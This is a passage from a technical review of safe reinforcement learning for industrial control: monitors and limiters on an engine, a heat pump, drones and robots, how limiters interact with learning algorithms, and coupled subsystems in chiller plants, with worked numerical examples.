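The first two columns describe the same policy, yet one test has eight times as many violations as the other. The load errors and efficiencies are close but not identical, which suggests two separate runs. Bedei and colleagues do not explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely cause, because a count of 19 would typically vary by only four or five between runs if violations occurred independently.

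The monitor may account for the difference. If it was on in the first test and off in the second, the policy and monitor together produced 19 violations, and the policy alone produced 159. Alternatively, the engine, its conditions or the sequence of load targets may have changed. In that case, violation counts from single runs are a poor measure of any policy, and the comparison with 330 is also less certain. Citing the 19 violations as evidence that the agent learned to be safe requires knowing whether the monitor was running.

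The fall from 159 violations to 4 is encouraging, but it comes from three short tests and excludes any violations during the 120,000 training cycles between them. The penalty for steep pressure rises did not increase during those cycles, which Bedei and colleagues attribute to the slow changes and lower noise. They also argue that the monitor could be off only because the agent had first learned a safe policy with its help. However, the trial moved the engine in only one new direction, and violations happened to fall as it did. A different goal might have led the policy towards steeper pressure rises, and with the monitor off, only the penalty in the reward could have prevented them.

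The final policy also followed the load less accurately, with a typical error 70% larger than at the start of the trial. Part of the improvement in safety and ethanol use may therefore have come from doing the original task less well.

### How many trials a boundary needs

A combination of commands can look safe because the engineers have not tried it often enough. Suppose one combination causes a violation in 2% of cycles. The chance of seeing no violation in 20 cycles is 67% (0.98^20), and the engineers need about 150 cycles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The engine runs 45,000 cycles an hour, so an agent that kept using that combination would cause about 900 violations an hour.

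The number of directions also grows quickly with the number of commands. If the search tries every combination of raising, lowering or holding each command, two commands give 8 directions, three give 26 and five give 242. With three commands, five classes of preceding cycle and 150 cycles at one setting in each direction, the search needs 19,500 cycles, which take 26 minutes on this engine. With five commands, the search takes four hours.

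Such a search is impractical on a plant that responds slowly. On the heat pump that Garg and colleagues studied, one trial takes about five minutes, so 19,500 would take about 68 days. Bedei and colleagues name their long measurement run as a key limitation. They suggest measuring the boundary during training, but warn that a moving limit changes the conditions under which the agent learns.

### Searching for the best setting instead

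Garg and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, do without a separate measurement run. Their agent looks for the most efficient setting and approaches the boundary only when a better setting might lie in that direction, but the engine's search goes to the boundary in every direction, even where the agent has nothing to gain.

The agent changes one setting and waits for the heat pump to settle. On the test bench, this means the measured value stays within 1 degree of the setting for two minutes. The software then averages the efficiency over one minute. Each trial gives one point on a curve of efficiency against setting, and a statistical method called *Gaussian process regression* estimates the rest of the curve and its uncertainty. This model predicts only efficiency, so it cannot predict whether an untried setting will exceed the pressure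 limit.

A barrier function handles the pressure. It is a different kind from those described earlier, because its value is small far from the limit and grows steeply as the measured pressure approaches it. The engineers choose its shape by trial and error before the experiment. When the agent moves beyond the settings it has already tried, the step is

step = ε / B

where B is the value of the barrier function at the edge of the tried range and ε is a constant, 30 in the simulation. When B reaches 170, which corresponds to 1 bar below the pressure limit, the exploration stops. Just before that point a step is about 30/170, or 0.18 degrees. In the simulated heat pump, the last bar of pressure corresponds to 1.3 degrees, so such a step raises the pressure by about 0.14 bar and leaves most of the margin.

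This rule is safe only if the plant responds gradually. If the pressure rose by 2 bar within a tenth of a degree, the same step would break the limit, because nothing in the method predicts the rise. Garg and colleagues warn that too large an ε can also cause a violation. The barrier value that guides the steps is an average over the settled period, so it may miss a short pressure peak between settings.

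They state what the engineers must know or have beforehand:

- A safe starting setting, 15 degrees in this case.
- A measurement of every quantity that has a safety constraint.
- A feedback controller that already brings the plant stably to each setting.
- A constraint that limits the setting from one side only, with the constrained quantity rising or falling steadily as the setting changes.

When these conditions are met, a few trials can show which direction is dangerous. The agent tries the starting setting, then one setting on each side of it, and records which side makes the barrier function rise.

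In the simulation, the agent settled on 23.7 degrees after 18 trials, or an hour and a half, without breaking the pressure limit. The true optimum was 24 degrees, inside the 1 bar margin. An agent that chose settings at random needed 25 trials, and one that always chose the most uncertain setting needed 22, and both broke the limit. These agents could choose any setting from 3 to 40 degrees and had no information about pressure, so the comparison does not show how the method would perform against another method designed to respect the limit.

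### The tests on the car

Garg and colleagues later tested the method on a car in a climate chamber, under the three sets of conditions in the table. They changed the pressure limit as well as the weather to see whether the agent would adapt.

| Condition | Pressure limit (kPa) | Best setting (degrees) | Setting at which pressure reaches the limit | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 1,900 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 7 |
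| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 2,100 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 8 |
| 40 °C, 30% humidity, faster compressor | 2,300 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 7 |

The agent broke no pressure limit in its 22 trials, and its final settings came within 2% of the best efficiency in all three conditions. That is a good result for a search that took a few hours at most, but it is a weak test of the barrier function. The best setting was never more than 1 degree from the starting one, so the agent had little reason to approach the boundary. In the first condition, its highest setting was 18 degrees, more than 3 degrees below the critical one. A fixed range from 12 to 18 degrees would have been safe in all three conditions and contained every optimum.

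The start of the exploration also relied on such a range. In the simulation, the first steps to either side were only 0.5 degrees, in case the starting point was close to the boundary. On the car, the feedback controller responded poorly to such small changes, so Garg and colleagues used steps of 3 degrees. The agent takes these steps before it knows which direction raises the pressure, and no barrier value limits them, so the engineers had to know already that settings from 12 to 18 degrees were safe.

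Garg and colleagues also measured the heat pump at settings from 3 to 30 degrees, well past the critical setting in each condition, to find the true optimum for comparison. The car ran with limits of 2,100 and 2,300 kPa in other tests, so exceeding 1,900 kPa was probably harmless. But the researchers also used these measurements to set the parameters of the efficiency model, which stayed fixed during the agent's trials. The agent therefore benefited from a survey that included the unsafe region. A test on a new car, with parameters chosen beforehand, would be better evidence that the method works without such a survey.

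The 69% saving in calibration time covers the whole development process from concept to vehicle tests. Much of it comes from not having to build and tune simulation models, so it does not measure how quickly the agent finds a safe boundary. The trials dealt with only one of the heat pump's safety constraints. An existing safety algorithm handled the temperature at the compressor's outlet and the state of the refrigerant at its inlet.

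### Where a measured limit stops applying

A measured limit is valid only in conditions like those in which it was measured. In the car at 35 °C, raising the pressure limit from 1,900 to 2,100 kPa moved the critical setting from 21.2 to 25.3 degrees. If that trend continued, the pressure would reach 2,300 kPa at about 29.4 degrees. In the hotter and more humid condition, with the compressor running faster, it reached 2,300 kPa at 24 degrees. An engineer who had extrapolated from the milder measurements would have set the action limit more than 5 degrees too high.

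Engineers can repeat the measurement for each condition, as Garg and colleagues did, but this multiplies the number of trials again. They can also measure in the worst condition they expect and accept a tighter limit in all the others. In either case, the limiter should detect when the plant has left the measured conditions and fall back on a setting known to be safe there. The engine's monitor had no limits for the high-ethanol region, so the engineers switched it off.

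## Applying the limit during learning

When the engine's monitor moved a command back towards the starting point, the engine carried out a different command from the one the agent had chosen. Most limiters create this difference between the *proposed action* and the *executed action*. Each training record pairs an action with a reward and a next state, so the engineers have to decide which of the two actions to store. The right choice depends on the limiter and the learning algorithm.

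*On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from actions sampled from the current policy. They make an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from data recorded with any controller. They usually train a *critic*, a function that estimates the total future reward for each state and action, and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

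### Clipping

Suppose the tank's heater is limited to 3 kW, and the policy draws its power from a Gaussian with a mean of 3.5 kW and a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. About 84% of the proposals exceed the limit, and clipping reduces them all to 3 kW. An on-policy algorithm should store the proposal rather than the clipped value, because the Gaussian gives the probability of proposals. The limiter then counts as part of the plant, which responds identically to proposals of 3.2 kW and 3.8 kW.

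If the software stores the executed 3 kW instead, the algorithm treats it as a draw 0.5 kW below the mean. Suppose 3 kW did worse than expected because the water was already too hot. The algorithm then makes 3 kW less probable by moving the mean up, away from the lower powers that would have done better. The other 16% of the draws still pull the mean down, but the total downward pull is weaker. If every power below 3 kW earns one point, 3 kW earns none, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average, the total pull is less than a third of what it would be with stored proposals.

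Off-policy algorithms can train on either the proposed or the executed action, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain. The executed action produced the reward and the next state, so a critic trained on it describes the plant itself. However, this critic has no data above 3 kW, so its estimates there are guesswork. The algorithm must therefore clip the policy's output before the critic evaluates it, or the policy may move towards a power whose value the critic overestimates. A critic trained on proposed actions learns that all powers above 3 kW have the same value, which is correct but does not push the policy back below the limit. Storing both actions lets the engineers choose between them later.

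### Squashing and masking

*Squashing* passes the policy's output through a smooth function that cannot leave the permitted range. For the heater, the power could be

P = 1.5 × (1 + tanh z)

where the policy draws z from a Gaussian and P always lies between 0 and 3 kW. Each z gives one P and each P comes from one z, so the software can store either, provided that the algorithm computes the probability of the quantity it stored. Putting P into the Gaussian formula for z gives wrong probabilities, because the curve crowds many values of z into the last few watts. Storing z is safer, since rounding near the ends can make different values of z give the same P.

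Squashing slows learning near the ends of the range. At z = 0 the power changes by 1.5 kW per unit of z, but at z = 3, where the heater runs at 2.99 kW, it changes by only 0.015 kW. An agent that has settled close to full power is therefore slow to learn that it should use less.

*Masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy draws one. Suppose a heater has settings of 1, 2 and 3 kW, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When the limiter forbids 3 kW, the masked policy chooses 1 kW with probability 0.4 and 2 kW with probability 0.6. The proposed and executed actions are the same, but the software must store the mask with them. If it records the probability of 2 kW as 0.6 and later recomputes it without the mask, it gets 0.3. PPO would then use a probability ratio of 0.5, as if the probability of choosing 2 kW had halved, even though the policy had not changed.

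When commands are continuous, the software needs a description of the whole permitted set so that it can draw commands from it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that such methods rely on sets with a special structure, because they often must compute centres or boundary points quickly. This is easy for a single range, but harder when several constraints on outcomes together determine which commands the limiter permits.

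### Projection and the safety layer

*Projection* replaces a proposed action that breaks the limit with the nearest permitted action. When the limit is a fixed range for each command, this is the same as clipping. When the limit applies to an outcome of the commands, the nearest permitted action depends on how strongly each command affects that outcome.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a form of projection that takes only a few arithmetic operations. Their *safety layer* sits after the policy and uses a linear model of the constrained quantity:

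c(next) = c + g · a

Here c is the present value, a is the list of commands, and g lists the sensitivities, which say how much each command changes c in one step. A neural network computes g from the state. If C is the ceiling on c, and the proposal threatens only this one constraint, the correction is

λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

executed action = a − λg

Suppose the temperature is 78, the ceiling is 80, the sensitivities are (2, 1) and the agent proposes (1, 1). The predicted temperature is 78 + 2 + 1 = 81, which is 1 above the ceiling. The multiplier λ is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, so the layer subtracts 0.2 × (2, 1) and sends (0.6, 0.8). The predicted temperature is now 78 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 80. The layer reduces the first command more because that command has more effect on the temperature. Reducing the first command alone would take a change of 0.5, which is larger than the combined change's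 length of about 0.45.

The formula can fail when two constraints matter at once. Suppose the plant also has a pressure limit of 10 bar, a current pressure of 9.9 bar and pressure sensitivities of (−1, 1). The proposed action (1, 1) would leave the pressure at 9.9 bar, so the layer corrects only for temperature. But the corrected action (0.6, 0.8) raises the pressure to 10.1 bar. The nearest action that meets both constraints is about (0.63, 0.73). Finding it requires either a general optimisation routine or a check of each combination of constraints, and Dalal and colleagues describe both. They considered the one-constraint assumption reasonable for a vehicle avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

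Clipping the action after the layer has corrected it can also push the predicted temperature back over the limit. If the first actuator's minimum is 0.7, the plant receives (0.7, 0.8) and the predicted temperature is 80.2. The software therefore has to include the actuator's range among the constraints when it computes the correction.

Dalal and colleagues reported no constraint violations while their agents learned in simulation. They had first trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending any episode that broke a constraint. Their count excludes any violations in those episodes. For real plants, they intended to use operating logs instead, but the network could not learn the sensitivities from logs like those of the cooling plant, in which many commands never varied.

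The layer also checks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real ones to leave room for inertia, which helps if the plant can stop within that margin. A small margin would not help the diverging plant described earlier. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this method on their drone tasks, training did not converge.

### Substituting a backup action

A limiter can also replace a forbidden action with a random permitted action, a fixed neutral action or a backup controller's command. The limiter then only has to check whether an action is permitted, without searching for the nearest permitted one.

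*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) compared replacement with projection as ways to make a robot's fail-safe trigger less often. The robots already had this fail-safe, which stopped them before a collision. The replacement method drew random actions until one passed the check, and sent a neutral action if none did. The projection method looked for a collision-free position near the one the agent was heading for.

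In simulated navigation tasks, projection reduced emergency stops much more than replacement did, because replacement's random draws often failed to find a permitted action. In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, both methods reduced emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Projection slightly reduced performance there, but replacement did not.

When the limiter replaces an action because of what the agent proposed, an on-policy algorithm should store the proposed action, as with clipping. Storing the replacement would credit the policy with an action it might rarely choose. Some backup controllers instead take over because of the state, and may stay in control for many steps. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with simulated legged robots. A recovery controller took over whenever a robot left a chosen region, and brought the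 robot back towards a standing position.

If the software stores the recovery controller's commands as the policy's own, each update is biased towards that controller's behaviour. A common correction weights each record by the action's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the recovery controller. This fails if the recovery controller always gives the same command in the same state, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues instead leave the recovery controller's steps out of the policy's update, but keep the rewards from those steps in the total. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how to change the policy to improve the combined performance of the policy and the recovery controller.

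The clearest test used a simulated four-legged robot that fell in 8.7% of its recovery attempts. Training reached the required reward in all ten runs with this correction, but in only two of ten without it. Across three robots, the full method also had 21 to 255 times fewer falls than standard PPO, but this mostly shows the value of a good recovery controller, which standard PPO did not have.

### Action aliasing

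In the temperature example, the proposal (1.4, 1.2) gives a prediction of 82, and the safety layer again sends (0.6, 0.8). A proposal of (2.6, 1.8) gives a prediction of 85, and the layer replaces it with the same action. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. These proposals have the same effect on the plant and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which of them is closest to the permitted region.

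The loss affects only some directions. When the layer is correcting a proposal, a small change in the proposal changes the executed action by that change multiplied by

I − (g gᵀ)/(g · g) = [0.2, −0.4; −0.4, 0.8]

where I is the identity matrix and the semicolon separates the two rows. A change of (0.2, 0.1), straight away from the limit, gives (0, 0). A change of (0.1, −0.2), parallel to the limit, passes through in full. The agent can therefore still find the best point along the limit, but gets no information about whether to move away from it. At a corner where two constraints apply to two commands, small changes in any direction may have no effect.

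Aliasing does little harm if the best action lies on the limit, because the layer moves every proposal beyond the limit to that action anyway. But the agent can get stuck if the best action lies inside the limit. Suppose the best heater power is 2 kW and the limit is 3 kW, but the policy's mean has drifted to 5 kW with noise of 0.5 kW. Only about one proposal in 30,000 falls below the limit. The layer reduces all the others to 3 kW, so they earn the same reward. Proposals below the limit become even rarer as the engineers reduce the exploration noise.

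### Safeguard in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can treat the projection as part of the environment, in which case the learning algorithm needs no changes and the critic rates proposed actions. They can also treat the projection as the policy's last layer. The critic then rates executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how each change in the policy would affect the action after projection.

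Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs, and that the two make identical updates when an on-policy algorithm uses a critic that rates only states. The designs differ for deterministic policies, which follow the slope of the critic's estimate. In the environment version, aliasing makes a perfect critic's slope zero in the direction away from the limit. A real critic has errors, which may leave some slope for the policy to follow. In the policy version, the matrix above multiplies every update, so the information is always lost.

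The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each variant: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, the environment version did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several training runs of the policy version failed to converge.

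The remedies all used the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For the environment version, Markgraf and colleagues subtracted this distance from the reward. For the policy version, they either added it to the policy's loss at each step or trained a second critic to predict the total of future distances.

On all four tasks, both remedies improved the policy version's results, and the better of the two did at least as well as the environment version with penalties. The added loss has no effect once a proposal reaches the limit, but the second critic can move proposals further inside it because it also counts later corrections. The second critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, while the added loss did better on the obstacle task, where the best route usually runs along the limit.

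These gains required 3 to 12 times as much computing time as the environment version. Each remedy's results also come from the best of four weights. Engineers may be unable to run training four times on real equipment to choose a weight, which makes the unmodified environment version more attractive than its scores alone suggest.

### Penalties for corrected actions

A penalty has to be strong enough to change the agent's behaviour without discouraging useful actions near the limit. In one navigation task, Thumm and colleagues gave the agent a fixed penalty for each emergency stop. A penalty of 0.01 did not reduce the stops, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent prioritise avoiding them over everything else, and its performance fell sharply.

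A fixed penalty also leaves most of the aliasing in place, because proposals of 3.1 kW and 5 kW receive the same penalty. A penalty that grows with the distance beyond the limit, like the engine's, encourages the agent to move back toward the limit even when its proposals are far outside it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the squared size of the correction.

Such a penalty can still reduce performance when the best action lies on the limit. Suppose the best heater power is 3 kW, which is also the limit, and the exploration noise is 0.5 kW. With a mean of 3 kW, half the proposals exceed the limit, and the average squared excess is 0.125. Lowering the mean to 2.5 kW reduces that average to 0.019, so the penalty encourages the agent to use less power than it should. This may partly explain why every remedy made the on-policy algorithm slightly worse on Markgraf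 and colleagues' obstacle task.

### Whether a limiter costs final performance

A limiter can slow learning without lowering the best performance the agent could eventually reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a *perfect filter* does not lower this best performance. Such a filter permits every action that keeps the plant in the recoverable set and replaces every other action with one that does. It leaves a safe policy unchanged, so the policy earns the same reward as it would without the filter, and the best policy with the filter is at least as good as the best safe policy. It cannot be better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

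The result depends on several assumptions:

- Training starts inside the recoverable set.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time.
- The reward is bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem without safety constraints.

Real plants rarely meet all of these requirements. Heat exchangers gradually foul, and learning algorithms for continuous commands often stop at a suboptimal policy. The requirement for a perfect filter is even harder to meet. Stricter limits can exclude the best safe action, as a narrow range would have done for the simulated heat pump.

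In Oh and colleagues' simulated car experiments, approximate filters did not reduce performance. When the car had to reach a goal, the filtered agents scored about as well as an unfiltered agent. When it had to drive fast around a circle near a wall, the stricter check, which simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting an action, led to faster learning and a higher final score. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented crashes that would have taken up training time. These filters were permissive enough for the two tasks, but the results do not show how much a tighter filter would reduce performance.

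### Running the policy without its limiter

The proof covers the policy and filter together, and a policy trained behind a filter may depend on it. For example, if a heater policy always proposes 5 kW and the filter always reduces this to 3 kW, the water settles at 80 °C. If someone removes the filter and the heater can supply 5 kW, the water boils.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The table shows the average total reward per flight, out of a maximum of 250, with and without the filter after training.

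| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy trained without a filter lost about 22 points when the researchers added one, partly because the filter kept correcting its proposed actions, which made the flight jerky. The policy that scored best with the filter lost most of its reward without it. A penalty weight of 10 avoided that loss on average, though the results without the filter varied much more. Every policy broke constraints without the filter, even the one trained with the heaviest penalty, so policies with a high reward still needed the filter.

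The researchers then trained policies in a simulation of a real drone and flew them on the drone itself, with the filter on for every flight. The average reward, out of 375, was 263.5 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty and 316.1 for the best policy trained with the filter. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking constraints reached 311.7. Most of the improvement was possible without filtering during training, but the policy trained with only the penalty broke constraints in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the best filtered one. Those violations could have caused crashes if the training had been done on a real drone.

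This kind of dependence may also explain why the engine policy's two violation counts differ so much. Engineers can check for it by recording how often the limiter still intervenes late in training.

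## Limits on subsystems that affect one another

The limiters described so far each protect a single plant. In large installations, engineers often set limits for one subsystem at a time. Even if each limit is correct for its own subsystem, the limits together can permit a combination of commands that damages the installation. The cause is *coupling*, the influence of one subsystem's state or action on another.

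### A shared budget

Suppose two machines release heat into the same cooling-water pipe, one downstream of the other. Each machine is limited to warming the water by 6 degrees, and the pipe tolerates a total rise of 10. Either machine can safely run at its limit while the other is idle. If both run at their limits, the water warms by 12 degrees and the pipe fails, although neither machine has exceeded its limit.

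The pipe is safe only if u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10, where u₁ and u₂ are the two temperature rises. Separate limits cannot express this condition, because they permit every combination of individually allowed values. They are safe only if they add up to 10 or less, so equal limits must fall to 5 each. Those limits forbid the safe pair (6, 2), which warms the water by only 8 degrees. Limits of 6 and 4 would permit (6, 2) but forbid (2, 6), which is equally safe. If each machine can produce any rise from 0 to 6, about 94% of the possible pairs are safe, but equal limits of 5 permit only 69%.

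The loss grows with the number of machines. Ten machines that share the same budget get 1 degree each, even when nine are idle.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of this problem. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's choice must be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1. Separate limits therefore permit only (0, 0), even if (1, 0), which is also safe, earns the highest reward.

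A designer can also make the opposite mistake and permit any action that is safe for at least one behaviour of the other agent. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives an example in which each of two agents sees only its own state, 0 or 1, and the plant is unsafe only when both states are 1. If each limiter accepts state 1 because the plant is safe when the other agent is at 0, both agents can move to 1 at the same step. A limiter that sees only part of the plant must therefore accept a local state only if the plant is safe for every possible state of the rest.

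### Feedback between subsystems

A shared budget fails when both units act at once. Feedback between subsystems builds up over several steps, and can continue even when the agents do nothing. Take two chemical reactors that preheat each other's feed. Each follows the earlier model with a = 0.9 and actions within ±1, so its deviation stays within 10 when it runs alone. Together they follow

x₁(k+1) = 0.9 · x₁(k) + c · x₂(k) + u₁(k)

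x₂(k+1) = 0.9 · x₂(k) + c · x₁(k) + u₂(k)

where c is the strength of the cross-influence. When both reactors have the same deviation, each step multiplies it by 0.9 + c before the actions are added. Control engineers call this shared movement the *common mode*.

| Cross-influence c | Factor of the common mode | Bound on each deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 50 |
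| 0.1 | 1 | None: the deviation can drift by 1 per step |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | None: the deviation grows even without any action |

With c = 0.2, if both agents send +1 at every step from rest, both deviations pass 10 at the eighth step and reach 57 after 20 steps. Testing each reactor while holding the other at its normal temperature would not reveal the danger. The first reactor, for example, settles as usual when x₂ is held at zero.

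The agents' ability to recover also depends on both agents' actions. If both correct with full effort, they can keep a common deviation of up to 10 from growing. If one sends zero, the other can do this only up to 5. If one explores with +1 while the other corrects with −1, their effects on the average deviation cancel, and any positive average grows by 10% at each step.

### The small-gain condition

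The bounds in the table come from treating each reactor as a disturbance to the other. If the second deviation stays within X₂, its effect on the first is at most c · X₂ per step. The earlier formula for a plant with a disturbance then gives

X₁ = (1 + c · X₂) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 + (c / 0.1) · X₂

The factor c/0.1, called the *gain* from the second reactor to the first, is how much each unit of deviation in the second adds to the bound on the first. The gain is 0.5 for c = 0.05 and 2 for c = 0.2.

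A deviation in the first reactor affects the second, which then affects the first again. The round trip multiplies the deviation by both gains. If their product is below 1, each further round trip adds less than the one before and the total stays finite. This is the *small-gain condition*:

[c₁₂ / (1 − a₁)] · [c₂₁ / (1 − a₂)] < 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the subsystems' own factors, both between 0 and 1. The size of the second subsystem's influence on the first is c₁₂, and the size of the first's influence on the second is c₂₁. For c = 0.05 the product is 0.25, and solving X = 10 + 0.5X gives the bound of 20. For c = 0.2 the product is 4.

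The action limit does not appear in the condition, so a tighter fixed limit only delays the growth when c = 0.2. Agents limited to ±0.1 still push the deviations past 10, but take 26 steps instead of 8.

The bound can be unacceptably large even when the condition is met. With influences of 0.2 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, the product is 0.8, and the bounds on the two deviations are 150 and 70. If only one reactor influences the other, the product is zero, but an influence of 0.2 still raises the bound on the affected reactor from 10 to 30.

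The condition can also be too strict, because it ignores the signs of the influences. If the influences are 0.2 and −0.2, the product used in the condition is 4, but the second reactor's response counteracts the first's deviation. The reactors settle, with oscillations that shrink by about 8% per step.

Checking subsystems in pairs is not enough when there are more than two. Two reactors with c = 0.05 have a bound of 20. But three that all influence one another have a common-mode factor of 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1, so they can drift without limit, and a fourth raises the factor to 1.05.

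### Coupling in a chiller plant

Luo and colleagues describe cooling experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane in which one learning agent issued many coupled commands to real equipment. One site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

A chiller plant moves heat between two water loops. The chilled-water loop carries heat from the building to the chillers. The condenser-water loop carries it from the chillers to cooling towers, which release it outdoors by evaporation. The chillers all feed a common supply pipe, so the water temperature in that pipe depends on several machines.

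At one site, the agent's 12 commands included separate temperature targets for three chillers, each between 40 and 52 °F (4 to 11 °C), and targets for the cooling towers and the water flow. Five commands set how many chillers, towers and pumps should run.

Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, show how two of these numbers combine. Their formula for the condenser-water flow is

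flow = S × (a₁ − a₂ × (number of pumps − number of chillers))

where S is the sum of the pump speeds, and a₁ and a₂ are constants that engineers fit to the plant. The formula agreed well with measurements from a real facility for different numbers of pumps and chillers.

In an invented example, a₁ is 1, a₂ is 0.1 and each pump runs at a speed of 1. With two pumps and two chillers, the total flow is 2, or 1 per chiller. If the agent turns off one chiller, the total falls to 1.8. If all of that water passes through the remaining chiller, its flow rises by 80%, although the pump commands have not changed. Checking the numbers of pumps and chillers against separate ranges would not detect this increase.

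Coupling also made savings possible. Colder condenser water requires more power in the towers but less in the chillers. In the cases that Luo and colleagues examined, the existing rule-based controller used a fixed target for this temperature. The agent usually chose a lower target, and total power use tended to be lower under similar conditions. A tight separate limit on the towers could have prevented these savings.

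### Choosing from permitted combinations

At each five-minute step, the software generated about 100,000 combinations of the agent's 12 commands that satisfied the 59 action constraints. It built them one command at a time, discarding values that broke a constraint before moving on to the next command.

Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained measurements for each combination over the next 15 minutes. For a temperature with an upper limit, they predicted the highest value in that period. The software rejected a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks exceeded the limit. For example, if the limit is 45 °F, an average of 44.6 °F plus a standard deviation of 0.6 °F gives 45.2 °F, so the software rejects the combination.

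The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest total of predicted energy use and a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of steps it explored, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.

Checking complete combinations avoids the losses from separate limits, but the safety margin depends on how much the networks' predictions differ, not on how wrong they are. If all ten networks learned the same wrong relation between pumps and temperature, their predictions would match and the margin would be small.

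One constraint required a forecast much longer than 15 minutes. To prevent wear, the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to set the number of chillers running and let the learned model choose the other commands. This made the prediction easier, but the agent could no longer learn a better way to set that number.

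### When constraints leave no permitted action

Limits on separate units can conflict, like the rate limit and state-dependent limit described earlier. Suppose each of the two machines on the shared pipe must warm the water by at least 5.5 degrees to work properly, and may warm it by at most 6. Each machine can meet its own limits, but together they warm the water by at least 11 degrees, which exceeds the pipe's limit of 10.

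This kind of conflict occurred in the chiller experiments. Some action constraints depended on values the facility managers had chosen, and at some control steps the software found no action that satisfied every constraint. The managers had never had to write their requirements as exact inequalities before. Luo and colleagues traced the conflicts and revised the constraints with Trane.

They found other excessive constraints by comparing the agent with the rule-based controller, which sometimes took actions that the agent's constraints forbade, and they relaxed those constraints. If the rule-based controller used an action before, that is evidence that the action can be safe alongside the other commands the controller was sending at the time. In a coupled plant, the same action may be unsafe with the agent's other commands.

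The plant automatically returned to the rule-based controller when no permitted action remained or when the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also disable the agent manually, and after a manual shutdown Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

The building system can also cause a violation of a shared limit by changing a command after the agent has checked it. Suppose the agent checks the pair (6, 4) against the pipe's limit and sends it. If the building system then raises the second command to 5 to satisfy a rule about that machine alone, the total becomes 11. Any software that changes one command after the joint check should therefore trigger a new check of the whole combination.

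### What the chiller experiments found

Each experiment lasted three months, and the agent and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use was about 9% lower under the agent at one site and 13% lower at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests, so the savings over an untuned one might have been larger.

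Luo and colleagues break down the savings for one site, where the agent saved more in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather with high demand, the equipment ran close to capacity, which left the agent fewer choices. Savings also increased during the experiment, but more training data, software repairs and cooler weather could all have contributed, so the increase does not show how much the agent improved by learning.

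Luo and colleagues also report how often the agent satisfied each outcome constraint at one site. It did so most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers broke some constraints that the team had set too tightly and later revised.

This is reasonable evidence that the agent was no worse than existing practice over three months. It is weaker evidence that the constraints protected the plant, because the agent, the hand-written rules and the automatic switch back to the old controller all contributed to the result. The switch also cut short the agent's worst violations. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test each protection separately.

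### Later evidence from cooling systems

There is still little published field evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues of 14–21% energy savings in a working data centre, using an agent trained on recorded data. These savings are larger than those in the chiller experiments, but the buildings and the controllers that the agents replaced were different. Energy savings also do not measure how often temperatures exceeded their limits. The 2026 paper describes safety during exploration as an especially serious problem for cooling supercomputers.

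The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. It cites a field study in which performance declined as conditions changed, and warns that simplified assumptions about occupancy or load make simulated results look better than they should.

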